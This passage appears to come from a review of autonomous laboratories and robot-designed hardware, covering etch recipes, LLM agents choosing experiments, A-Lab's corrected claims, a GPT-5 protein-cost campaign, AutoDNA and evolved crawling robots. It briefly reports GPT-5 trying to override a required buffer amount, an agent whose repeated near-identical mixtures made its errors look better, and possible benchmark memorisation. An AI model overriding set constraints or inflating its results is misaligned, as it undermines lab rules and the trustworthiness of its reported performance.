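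The review's other factor with a human reference is also 1.3. It comes from replayed data on how well electrolytes conduct, and it compares human choices with random search, which did slightly better. Nakayama's is therefore the only one of the 33 factors that directly compares a learned method with people. In the electrolyte study, a surrogate model needed a sixth as many experiments as random search. Adesiji and colleagues note that such factors can be multiplied if they refer to the same target score. Multiplying them here would put the surrogate model ahead of people by a factor of about 8, but the table does not establish that the targets were the same.

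### Engineers and algorithms developing a plasma etch

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), from the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, compared people and algorithms at developing a plasma etch, in which an electrically charged gas cuts tiny features into a silicon wafer. Engineers look for a recipe of pressures, powers, gas flows and temperatures that produces the right shape. Each real trial costs more than $1,000, so they typically test about a hundred of the many trillions of possible recipes.

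The team built a simulator of one etch step, which cuts a deep, narrow hole in a silicon dioxide film. Each recipe had 11 settings, and the simulator returned six measurements and a cross-sectional image of the hole. Players paid a notional $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch, and tried to meet the target at the lowest total cost. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting it.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to bring all six measurements within tolerance at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best of them met the target for $105,000.

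The team then ran three Bayesian optimisation algorithms 100 times each, starting from 32 recipes spread across the whole range of settings. Only 13 of the 300 runs met the target for less than $105,000. The team stopped the others at that cost, except for one, which met the target at $739,000.

The rules partly explain this poor result. The algorithms ordered one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers averaged four per batch, at $1,250 each. The algorithms also did not use the pictures. But even at $1,250 per recipe, the $739,000 run would have cost more than four times as much as the best engineer's.

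The algorithms did much better when the best engineer started the search. An algorithm then received the engineer's early recipes and results, along with narrower ranges for the settings, and chose all the remaining recipes. When the algorithm took over at the earliest point, fewer than half of the runs beat the engineer working alone. Later handovers lowered the cost up to a middle point, where the best algorithm had a median cost of $52,000, about half the engineer's. Beyond that point the cost rose again, because the engineer was still paying to test recipes when the algorithm would have chosen better ones.

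Much of the engineer's contribution was narrowing the ranges, which raised a random recipe's chance of success ninetyfold, from 0.003% to 0.27%. The team estimated that picking recipes at random within the narrower ranges would succeed for less than $105,000 in 13% of attempts. The best algorithm, searching the full ranges without help, did so in 11%.

The same difference helps to explain why Shields and colleagues' optimiser did well from a random start and Lam's algorithms did not. The optimiser chose from a short list of 192 combinations of ligand, base and solvent that chemists had drawn up, while Lam's algorithms had to search a huge range in which almost nothing worked. In both studies, people made better choices than the software early on but worse ones near the end.

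Halving an expert's cost is a more useful guide to industrial savings than a large improvement over random search. But the halving was measured on one simulated etch step, and the team identified the best handover point only after seeing the results. Kanarik and colleagues say companies would need a way to recognise that point in advance, and noise or drift in real equipment might move it. They also expect engineers to distrust recipes that change many settings at once without explanation. The saving is in money and may not extend to calendar time, because when an algorithm chooses one recipe at a time, each test must finish before the next can begin.

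Kanarik and colleagues see this work as part of an AI feedback loop, since better etching helps make the chips that run AI. They tested a small part of that loop. Making a chip takes hundreds of process steps, and nearly half of them use plasma.

### Tests of language-model agents in 2026

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model agent with Bayesian optimisation in new physical experiments. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food dye with water, always to the same total volume, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Each method had 48 attempts to match a target mixture. The table gives the number of mixtures needed to match each target within the instrument's error, and the smallest error reached by the end, in units of optical density.

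| Target | Agent: mixtures needed | Bayesian optimisation: mixtures needed | Agent: smallest error | Bayesian optimisation: smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 0.0030 | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 | 0.0081 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 11 | Not matched in 48 | 0.0100 | 0.0292 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 5, could not draw on any knowledge of colour because its instructions called the inputs x and the outputs y. It could write and run its own code. In every campaign it began with an equal mix of the four liquids, tested each liquid alone, and then fitted simple curves to the results. It had a Bayesian optimisation library but never used it. Akke and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which a statistical model handles the data, but here the agent chose the model itself.

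On the two targets that both methods matched, the agent needed 11 fewer mixtures. Bayesian optimisation chose its first 12 mixtures at random, so much of the gap may come from the agent's better start. A statistical method that started with the agent's first five mixtures might have closed most of it. The random start does not explain the failure on target 3, where Bayesian optimisation had 36 more attempts after its random choices and settled on a narrow group of red mixtures that never quite matched.

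Each method had only one run per target, so luck may have played a large part, and Qin and colleagues call for more experiments. The agent also repeated near-identical mixtures late in each run, which gave it more chances of a lucky reading and made its smallest errors look better. Two members of the team co-founded the company that makes the robot, although the company has no obvious stake in which method performs better. The choice of method made little difference to the time per mixture, since the agent took 19 seconds to choose each one and Bayesian optimisation took 16, while the robot needed about four and a half minutes. Using eleven fewer mixtures saved around 50 minutes.

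Wen and Liu (2026) set agents harder problems in *Autonomous Science Bench* but used no robot. Their six campaigns cover enzymes that cut DNA, biosensors, two kinds of catalyst, reaction conditions and magnetic alloys. Five replay published measurements, and the sixth uses a surrogate model. An agent orders designs in three or four batches, which cover at most 11% of those available. To pass, it must find enough good designs and deliver a model that ranks unseen designs well.

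Ten agents made three attempts at each campaign, and 51 of the 180 attempts passed. GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%, while the next best agent passed 44%. Astra's 18 attempts cost $190, compared with $7 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which passed 28%.

Of the 129 failed attempts, 29 missed only the requirement to find good designs, 34 missed only the ranking requirement and 66 missed both. The magnetic alloys were hardest, and only five of 30 attempts passed. Good alloys lie in two separate regions, but published research points to only one of them, and in nine attempts the agent never reached the other. In the enzyme campaign, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good designs, more than the 190 required, but so many were near-copies that it failed the requirement for variety.

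Even in failed attempts, the agents' designs were good 2 to 7.6 times as often as random picks by the second round, depending on the campaign. Many of these attempts would look successful in a study that compared them only with random search.

The benchmark ranks agents but does not measure how many experiments they save. Wen and Liu set the pass marks so that their own reference strategy would pass with at least 10% to spare. They estimated that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours per campaign, but no experts attempted the campaigns. They give no overall pass rate for Bayesian optimisation. In one catalyst campaign, the original study's Bayesian optimisation procedure found only four of the seven good catalysts needed to pass, though its ranking was good enough. Because the measurements are public, an agent may have seen some of the answers in training. Wen and Liu blocked known sources of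 answers during the tests, and plan to deal with memorisation by using unpublished results from live laboratories.

### Missing failures and work done before the search

None of the 33 factors in the review is below 1, meaning that no loop needed more experiments than the method it was compared with. Some closed loops probably do need more, since the algorithms in the Lam study usually lost to a good engineer when they worked alone. But a group whose loop loses to a simple method has little reason to publish the comparison, and about 60% of the studies that Adesiji and colleagues examined reported no comparison. The median of 6 is therefore probably higher than the typical saving across all attempts, though nobody knows by how much.

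The choice of target may raise the reported factors further. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the acceleration factor kept growing until the loop found the best design. Researchers typically calculate it either at a target they set themselves or at the best result of the campaign, and the second choice gives the highest factor. Publishing the whole curve of best scores for both methods would avoid this problem by letting readers calculate the factor at the score they need.

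The comparisons are also not fully independent, because researchers reuse convenient data. Several groups have tested algorithms on data from the structures that the Boston robot crushed. One set of measurements on oxygen-producing catalysts is the source of two of the review's acceleration factors, its largest enhancement factor, and a campaign in *Autonomous Science Bench*. An algorithm that suits these few data sets can appear to work better in general than it does.

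Each search in the table has between one and ten adjustable settings. Before such a search starts, someone has to decide which settings matter, how far each may vary and what to measure. Lam's engineer narrowed the ranges, and that alone made a random recipe 90 times as likely to work. Adesiji and colleagues point out that comparisons often leave out the experiments needed to set these limits and to develop the laboratory. They suggest running long campaigns on a finished system, which spreads that work over more results.

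## Case reports and user surveys from autonomous laboratories

Most autonomous laboratories publish only an account of a single campaign. These case reports often contain details that a comparison leaves out, such as which steps people still did, what broke, and whether the results held up when outsiders checked them. Many also claim a large saving in time, based on comparing how long the laboratory's work took, which is usually measured, with how long people would have taken, which is usually estimated.

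### A-Lab and its disputed compounds

A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating solid ingredients. Its first published campaign had 58 target compounds, including oxides and phosphates, that large-scale calculations had predicted to be stable. Software planned the recipes from published syntheses and calculated data. Robots did the experiments, and trained models interpreted the X-ray patterns of the products and helped choose the next experiments. The abstract of the 2023 *Nature* paper, as reproduced on the literature site QxMD, reports 41 "novel" compounds in 17 days of continuous operation, a success rate of 71%.

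The claim depended on the X-ray step. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, whose positions reflect the spacing of the atoms and whose heights reflect which elements occupy which positions. Two different materials can give very similar patterns. For example, a calculation may predict a compound in which two metals occupy separate, alternating positions, but in a hot furnace the metals may spread at random over those positions. This "disordered" material has the same formula as the predicted one and most of the same peaks, but chemists may have known about it for decades.

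In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that two thirds of A-Lab's claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds that the calculations had predicted.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, responded to early criticism in December 2023. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction* that acknowledged the concerns about both identification and novelty. After going through the patterns again by hand, they upheld the laboratory's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and listed the other four as inconclusive. The original abstract had counted 41 successes. The correction also redefines "novel"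 to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

If the list of 58 targets is unchanged, the success rate falls from 71% to 62%. The team gave up most of its claim that the materials were new, but conceded much less about whether it had identified them correctly. It now doubts a tenth of the successes, while its critics doubted two thirds. The corrected result is still respectable for a robot asked to make a particular powder, but it is weak evidence for the more striking claim that the robot discovers new materials.

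A-Lab also needs people to keep it running. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work halts and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the fault from bed. People also set the direction of research and refine the machines. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one instrument so that the robots could start it.

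Sisson says A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but doesn't say which tasks this covers or how anyone measured the human pace. If that rate held for the whole first campaign, its 17 days of work would have taken one person more than four and a half years. The dispute over what the campaign had made lasted about two years.

### GPT-5 and the cost of making a protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria to get lysate, a liquid containing the cells' protein-making machinery. They then add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, energy sources and chemical building blocks. Researchers use the method to prototype proteins quickly, but it is expensive and has many ingredients to adjust.

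*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a campaign by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost per gram of protein. The experiments used a standard test protein that glows green, so an instrument could estimate the yield from the brightness.

GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, designed the experiments for plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, plus standards and controls. A program rejected designs that broke the laboratory's rules, such as those on available reagents and volumes. Ginkgo's software then turned the accepted designs into commands for a set of automated carts, each with one instrument and a robot arm. The carts dispensed the liquids, kept most plates warm for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the yields, wrote notebook entries about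 them and designed the next batch.

The campaign had six steps:

| Step | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without data; staff improved the stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the results of Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 had the internet, a computer, more data and a rival laboratory's preprint; staff supplied better DNA and lysate |
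| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The team selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that experts had written |

These figures add up to 28,008 mixtures, slightly fewer than the 29,527 that Smith and colleagues report. Including follow-up tests, the project covered about 36,000 mixtures in six months. But results informed a new step only five times, each time after thousands of tests, whereas a typical Bayesian search updates its model far more often.

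The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with the previous record of $698 from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The new mixture also yielded 27% more protein per litre. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

GPT-5's choices account for only part of the 40% reduction in cost. The price of a litre of the reaction mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,280. Cheaper reagents, the part that GPT-5 adjusted, account for roughly $65 of the drop, and lysate and DNA account for the other $330 or so. The new mixtures used 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 units of DNA instead of 8.7. But the written method fixes both amounts for every reaction unless otherwise noted, so these savings seem to come from the set-up of the experiment. At the Stanford yield, the cheaper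 mixture would have brought the cost down to about $535 per gram. The higher yield accounts for the rest of the reduction.

The higher yield also has more than one possible cause. The large jump came in Step 3, when GPT-5 gained its new tools and the Stanford preprint. The staff introduced better DNA and lysate at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. GPT-5 does deserve credit for some of the chemistry, because it had suggested several of the ingredients behind Stanford's savings, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA, before it saw the preprint.

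The Stanford figures also come from Stanford's paper, not from a side-by-side test at Ginkgo, so differences in lysate, instruments and technique could explain part of the gap. A stronger test would have given a Bayesian optimiser or a team of biochemists the same carts, reagents and number of plates.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that the carts followed and bought the reagents GPT-5 specified. They also reduced the large differences in yield between copies of the same mixture, a problem recorded in GPT-5's notebook entries. Typical variation exceeded 40% in early plates, but the median fell to 17% after the staff diluted some stock solutions and stopped others from forming solids. People had fixed similar process faults during the Boston campaign.

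Of the 480 plates whose designs passed the check, only two had fundamental flaws. On one, GPT-5 tried to override the required amount of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells received too much liquid. On the other, a unit-conversion error left each well with only glucose and ribose, which can't make protein. The error rate before checking was higher, and the team had asked for twice as many designs as it needed because it expected some to fail.

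GPT-5 also learned mostly from 384-well plates, whereas the headline figure of $422 per gram comes from tests that people did by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, barely above the estimated 0.25 for Stanford's mixture. Another mixture was almost as cheap in tubes, at $430 per gram, and made 0.72 grams per litre in the wells. A laboratory that chose from the plate results alone would have missed the cheapest mixture.

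The team tried one of the leading mixtures on twelve other proteins. Six appeared clearly on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. A company that makes a different protein might therefore need another round of optimisation.

Everyone on the team worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo. In June 2026, Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Smith and colleagues believe this scale and speed would have been impossible without the autonomous laboratory, but they don't estimate how long people would have needed. For their main claim, which is about cost, they at least compare two measured yields.

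### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs experiments on DNA and RNA from a short typed request. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025 preprint) describes the system in detail, and a later version appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026.

Six language-model agents divide the work. A planner writes the procedure with help from an agent that searches the scientific literature, and another agent checks which reagents are in stock. A fourth suggests explanations when results are disappointing. The fifth turns procedures into code for the instruments, and the sixth schedules the code, runs it and checks the results.

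The system reduces each instrument to a few simple commands with plain-language descriptions. A machine that heats and cools samples, for example, has one command to set the temperature and one to start. When Wu and colleagues withheld these descriptions, the coding agent produced only an outline that no instrument could run. With the descriptions, it wrote working code and corrected an early version that would have heated and measured empty wells because a transfer step was missing.

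The clearest example of a closed experimental loop in AutoDNA is its search for a better way to build DNA with enzymes. The enzymes add one DNA letter at a time, so small losses accumulate. If 93% of strands gain each letter correctly, only 56% are complete after eight letters.

The agents began with a yield of 93.0% per letter. They switched to a different washing liquid, added a detergent, and raised the concentration of a cobalt salt, then those of the enzyme and the building blocks. The yield reached 98.0%. When they tried a shorter reaction time, the yield fell to 97.8%, and they stopped. A separate analysis of the final process found an average of 97.7% per letter, or 83% complete strands after eight letters, comparable to a published result that people had optimised by hand.

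The agents chose which ingredients to change, whereas in most of the searches described earlier, people had to list the options. But the search was short, and the agents changed roughly one thing at a time, as chemists conventionally do. They could also search the literature on DNA synthesis. Matching a known result under these conditions is easier than finding the best process for a problem that nobody has studied.

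For their longest test, Wu and colleagues had AutoDNA store a sentence in DNA and read it back. The system encoded 46 bytes of text, built 78 short strands, sequenced them and recovered the text without error. The run took 162.9 hours and used 25 instruments and 9,365 machine steps, and people only replenished reagents. It was a demanding test of whether software can coordinate thousands of steps for almost a week, though at about three and a half hours per byte, the process is too slow to be useful for data storage.

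中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, an article for the Japanese news site WirelessWire News, reports that the storage experiment in the *Nature* version took 11,382 machine operations. People still restock reagents and supplies and maintain the machines. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) adds that the *Nature* paper reports detecting a cancer mutation, and that AutoDNA ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster.

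In one example from the preprint, the planner produced several similar procedures for the DNA-building search, and the scheduling agent merged them so that the machines could handle many tubes together. This cut the total time from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7, a factor of 3.6. In another example, three users asked for three different experiments, and the agents moved one experiment to a free instrument. This cut the time from 472.7 minutes to 303.9, a factor of about 1.6.

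In both cases, the baseline is AutoDNA running the same work one job after another. The factors show that good scheduling saves time on shared equipment, more so when the jobs are similar. They don't measure AutoDNA's speed against that of a technician, who would also prepare the tubes for several similar procedures side by side, probably with a pipette that fills many at once.

### A catalyst search that kept people in the loop

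Edward Sargent and colleagues reported in *Joule* in 2025 on their search for a catalyst that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Sargent co-authored, gives a short account of the search.

Robots made powders of metal alloys, and a parallel test rig measured 30 catalysts in two hours. The team trained a statistical model on the composition of each alloy and on calculations of how strongly certain molecules stick to its surface. They chose a "glass-box" model, which shows a separate curve for each input. Scientists could redraw the curve for one of these molecules if it conflicted with what they knew about the reaction. The edited model then guided the search.

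This makes the project less autonomous than the Boston cell, which required no human decisions while it ran. The team wanted human judgement in the loop because chemists often know things that a small data set doesn't contain. The design also fits a finding from Lam Research's etching game, where an algorithm did best after an experienced engineer had narrowed the search.

According to Huerta and colleagues, the approach found a record-performing catalyst for propylene in five weeks, one-twelfth of the estimated 60 weeks that conventional experiments would have taken. They do not explain how the 60-week estimate was made or how many catalysts it assumes.

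It also attributes the saving to the editable model. But the conventional project in the estimate presumably lacks the robots and the parallel test rig as well, so the factor measures the combined effect of all three. A fair test of the editing would use the same equipment twice, once with the scientists' changes to the model and once without.

An even faster test rig would probably have shortened the project very little. At 30 catalysts in two hours, the rig could test 3,000 in 200 hours. Unless the team tested a very large number, it must have spent most of the five weeks on other work, such as making the powders, running the calculations and studying the results.

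### Measured times and estimated times

AutoBot, another robotic platform at Berkeley Lab, looked for ways to make good films of metal halide perovskites, materials for lights and lasers, in humid air. It tested about 1% of more than 5,000 combinations of four settings in a few weeks, and the laboratory says people would have needed up to a year. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a system that can search hundreds of recipes and reaction conditions.

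The reference behind each claim matters as much as the result:

| Laboratory | Result | Reference | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | About 100 times a person's speed | A human researcher | Not stated |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | $422 per gram | $698 per gram | Another laboratory's published result |
| AutoDNA (preprint) | 398.7 minutes | 1,434.7 minutes | The same work on AutoDNA, one job after another |
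| Carbon dioxide catalyst | 5 weeks | 60 weeks | An estimate |
| AutoBot | A few weeks | Up to a year | An estimate |

Every claim in the table that compares a laboratory's speed with people's relies on an estimate or an unstated baseline. The speedup is proportional to the estimate of how long people would have taken. If people would have found the propylene catalyst in 30 weeks, for example, the speedup falls from a factor of 12 to 6.

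An estimate of this kind also depends on a guess about how many samples people would test. AutoBot tested roughly 50 films. A researcher who made one film each working day would finish 50 in ten weeks and about 250 in a year. So an estimate of a year implies either that people would need several times as many films or that they would take much longer than a day over each one. Readers need to know which, because the time saved would come from the algorithm in the first case and from the robot in the second.

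The estimate also depends on which person the machine is compared with. Given the gap between senior and junior engineers in the Lam game, a machine could look twice as good if its makers compared it with a beginner. The people making the estimate have also usually built the machine and know the answer, so they may count every dead end that people might have explored but forget that an expert could have guessed well on the first day.

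A robot that tests 30 catalysts in two hours still saves time over a chemist who tests them one by one. But the factor of 12 in one report and the median acceleration factor of 6 in the controlled comparisons measure different things, since the first compares weeks of work and the second compares numbers of experiments.

A laboratory could improve on these estimates with little effort. Before a campaign begins, it could ask several outside experts how long they would need and write down their answers. It could also time a person doing a small part of the search by hand, as Kavalsky and colleagues did with computer simulations.

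### Companies: plans, contracts and results

Commercial laboratories have more reason than universities to care how long experiments take, but they publish less about it. Ginkgo is the clearest example of a company already selling this kind of work. According to Yellowstone Public Radio, it has pharmaceutical, agricultural and government contracts, and its projects include microbes for better fertiliser and proteins that help form snow or ice. In most of this work, scientists design the experiment and AI translates it into instructions for the robots. The GPT-5 project went further and gave GPT-5 much of the design work. The company's founders say that even then, people have to supply the right questions and constraints.

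A company may pay for robotic experiments simply to avoid buying the equipment, so customer contracts don't show that those experiments give an answer sooner than the company's own staff would.

Molly Gibson, president of future science at Lila Sciences in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described the company's plans in MobiHealthNews' *Emerging technologies in healthcare, part 3*. She said the company is building a "scientific superintelligence" with autonomous laboratories that can run the whole scientific method. She expects AI to take over tasks such as planning the layout of experimental plates, so that scientists can spend more time on creative work.

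Huerta and colleagues, whose team includes two Lila employees, make stronger claims for the company. They report that its system has already produced mRNA therapies that outperform existing commercial candidates, and better catalysts for making hydrogen. They cite no data for either result, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements are or whether the therapies have left the laboratory.

Periodic Labs, which wants to use AI and robotic experiments to find new materials, announced $300 million in funding in September 2025. One of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, co-wrote the original A-Lab paper. The funding shows that investors expect such laboratories to become valuable, but it is not evidence of any saving so far. It also pays for equipment that few university groups could afford, so the company may be able to test the idea on a larger scale.

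Published results that involve established companies are usually narrower. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and related policy, describes a 2021 project in which a company's control system remotely ran the robots of a government laboratory. They optimised a test for enzyme activity after trying only 7% of the possible combinations. This shows that a company can run experiments on someone else's robots. As with AutoBot and the sand-printing cell, though, the percentage of combinations tried doesn't measure how the system performs against people.

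*Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes an automated laboratory, reported by Zhang and colleagues, that improved an enzyme used to read DNA. After three rounds, its best version made 37% fewer sequencing errors than a commercial enzyme. The share of designs that counted as successes rose from about 60% in the first round to 65% and then 70%, so successful designs had not yet become harder to find. Beating a product that customers already buy is a more useful result than beating random search. However, the comparison measures only quality and doesn't include how long the company took to develop the commercial enzyme.

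### What users say, and a study that MIT disowned

Surveys can cover laboratories that never publish a case report. *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung et al., 2024) reports 102 responses from researchers in a range of institutions and roles, who were asked why they automate their work and what makes it difficult. Many wanted faster discovery, and many were concerned about what role would remain for human researchers. Some preferred partial automation to a fully self-driving laboratory for certain tasks.

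That preference fits the case reports, in which Ginkgo's staff prepared reagents by hand and the propylene team chose to keep chemists in the loop. For a rare or awkward step, a technician may be cheaper than a robot that needs months of development. But the survey's 102 volunteers are unlikely to represent the field, since people who already care about automation have more reason to answer. The survey is also better evidence of what researchers hope for than of how much time they have saved.

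For a while, a 2024 preprint seemed to supply the missing measurement from inside a company. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American materials company. According to the preprint, the company randomized when each team received an AI tool that proposed new materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, and the company supposedly filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. The preprint also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little.

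In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the preprint's data or findings and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. The preprint's figures therefore can't be used, even as a rough guide, to judge how well such tools work in companies, and MIT's decision is not evidence that the tools fail there.

The study was attractive because it supposedly followed ideas all the way to patents and products, while the case reports stop much earlier, at a powder, mixture or catalyst that performed well in a laboratory. The withdrawn figures were also plausible in that the gains shrank from 44% more materials to 17% more prototypes. Gains would probably shrink this way if testing and manufacturing are slower than proposing materials, but measuring by how much would require reliable data.

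The preprint did not cover robots, because its tool only proposed materials and left people to make and test them. Even if its data had been sound, they would not have shown what happens when machines take over those steps as well. To find out, a company could give autonomous laboratories to randomly chosen teams and record how long each project takes to reach a product. The answer would take years, and managers might prefer to give the equipment to the teams they expect to use it best.

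## Factories where robots build parts and robots designed by software

Most of the laboratories described so far make powders, films or liquids, which a robot can mix and measure without assembling anything. A car or a robot has many parts that must fit together, some of which must move. Two research projects automated both the design and the construction of simple robots, and a few companies now sell structures that software designed and robots assembled.

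### Robots that evolved in simulation

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) used software to design small crawling machines from bars, motors that changed a bar's length, and artificial neurons that controlled the motors. The machines had no sensors, so they could only repeat a pattern of movement.

The designer was an evolutionary algorithm, a conventional search method that copies good designs with random changes and does not build a surrogate model of what works. Each design's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in 12 cycles of its controller. The search began with 200 empty designs. The program repeatedly picked a parent, favouring those with high scores, and made a small change such as adding a bar or attaching a neuron to one. It then simulated the offspring and replaced another design with it. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations,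 or about 100,000 simulated machines. Usually, nothing moved for the first several tens of generations.

Another program turned the chosen stick figures into solid models, using ready-made designs for the joints and motor mounts. A 3D printer then made each body in one piece, including the ball joints, in 12 to 22 hours. People had told the simulator beforehand what the printer could make, and they snapped in the motors after printing. In the original account, the bodies left the printer already assembled, although a later review, *Toward Growing Robots*, describes the components as assembled by hand.

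The team built three machines. The real distances below are adjusted for the smaller scale of the printed versions.

| Machine | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance in reality (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

All three machines moved in the way the simulation predicted. But the limbs of the arrow and the pusher slipped on the surface because the simulated friction was unrealistic, and the machine with the worst simulated score went furthest in reality. The search could not correct for this because it received no results from the physical machines, so it was not a closed experimental loop. Lipson and Pollack wrote that evolution would eventually have to accept feedback from its physical products. They could not have built and tested every design, since printing 100,000 machines at even 12 hours each would have taken one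 printer about 137 years.

### A robot that built and tested its offspring

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) scored only real machines, so they could test far fewer designs. Their "mother robot", a commercial robot arm with a gripper and a hot-glue nozzle, built crawlers from motorised cubes 6 centimetres across and wooden cubes half that width.

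Each design was a list of one to five building instructions. Each instruction specified which cube to pick up, how to turn it, where to glue it and how its motor should swing. Software rejected designs that were too heavy, would topple during construction or had a motor that would hit a neighbouring cube. The arm built each accepted crawler and carried it to a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved in a few seconds. The fastest designs passed unchanged into the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm filled the other places by altering one design or joining parts of two.

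The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten crawlers. About 96% of construction attempts succeeded, and a failed crawler scored zero. The speeds below are averages for the best three crawlers in a generation.

| Experiment | Ground | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Carpet | 3.1 | 6.2 |
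| 4 | Foam | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 5 | Foam | 5.0 | 7.2 |

This was a closed experimental loop, although people still took every crawler apart and cleaned the glue off the cubes. In the fifth experiment, they also steadied crawlers that might have fallen over during construction and switched off motors that looked likely to hit something. That experiment began with designs that had done well earlier, which partly explains its fast start.

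The gains of 44% to 139% are relative to the first ten crawlers. Testing 100 random designs would also have found some faster than the first ten, and none of the five experiments measured how much of the gain random testing would have produced.

The experiments give better evidence of how the builder limits the designer. The gripper could lift only 550 grams, so no crawler could have more than three motorised cubes. In the first four experiments, every half-built crawler also had to stand unaided. In the fifth, people held the crawlers steady, and the shapes became more varied. The team had also made large changes to the designs more likely, so the human help was not the only cause. But in a separate calculation with 1.25 million random designs, removing the stability requirement raised a measure of variety from 8.9 to 23.2. A better search algorithm would not have found those extra shapes,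 because the arm could not have built them.

The crawlers could not build anything themselves, and the arm that made the last one was no better than when it made the first.

### Divergent's cars, aircraft and missiles

Divergent Technologies, a company in Torrance, California, uses software, metal 3D printers and robots to make vehicle structures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *One Factory, Any Product* (2026), the company has about 500 staff, supplies parts for more than ten car models and has contracts with more than 15 large defence contractors.

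Davies's *Digitise and dematerialise* describes how a design moved through the company in 2022. Engineers first specified the structure's required stiffness, loads and crash behaviour. An algorithm turned these requirements into a concept, which the customer could then adjust, for example by giving up some stiffness in one area to save weight. Detailed design and printing followed.

The core of the algorithm is topology optimisation. The software simulates a structure under load, removes material where it carries little load, adds material where the structure is weak, and repeats. This conventional optimiser relies on the physics of the part, not on patterns learned from earlier designs. 3D Printing Industry reported in 2023 that Divergent also used machine learning in the optimisation and in simulations of manufacturing, and Divergent calls its software "AI-enabled". Neither description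 specifies which calculations a learned model performs. The model might only replace a slow simulation with a quick estimate, which would save computing time without changing how the software designs.

Printing and assembly are the most automated steps. Factories usually hold parts in place with custom-made fixtures while joining them, and a new design needs new fixtures. ASME's *3D Printing Meets High Performance in Czinger Hypercars* explains that Divergent's robots instead hold the printed parts and glue them together, with lasers tracking their positions. Scott, in *Additive Manufacturing and Artificial Intelligence Combine for an Automated Solution*, describes a drone for the defence company General Atomics in which four printed parts replaced 180 conventional ones. Robots assembled it in under 20 minutes, using scans of the printed parts. These measurements automatically correct the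 position of the parts being assembled, but they don't affect the next design.

Divergent also has rigs for durability tests, a crash tower and equipment for testing heat and corrosion. A patent, *Adaptive production system* (2024), is the best evidence that test results might return to the designer automatically. It covers a controller that receives information from the design and assembly equipment and changes the settings of either. The patent doesn't show that the factory uses such a controller, and its abstract does not mention crash or durability tests.

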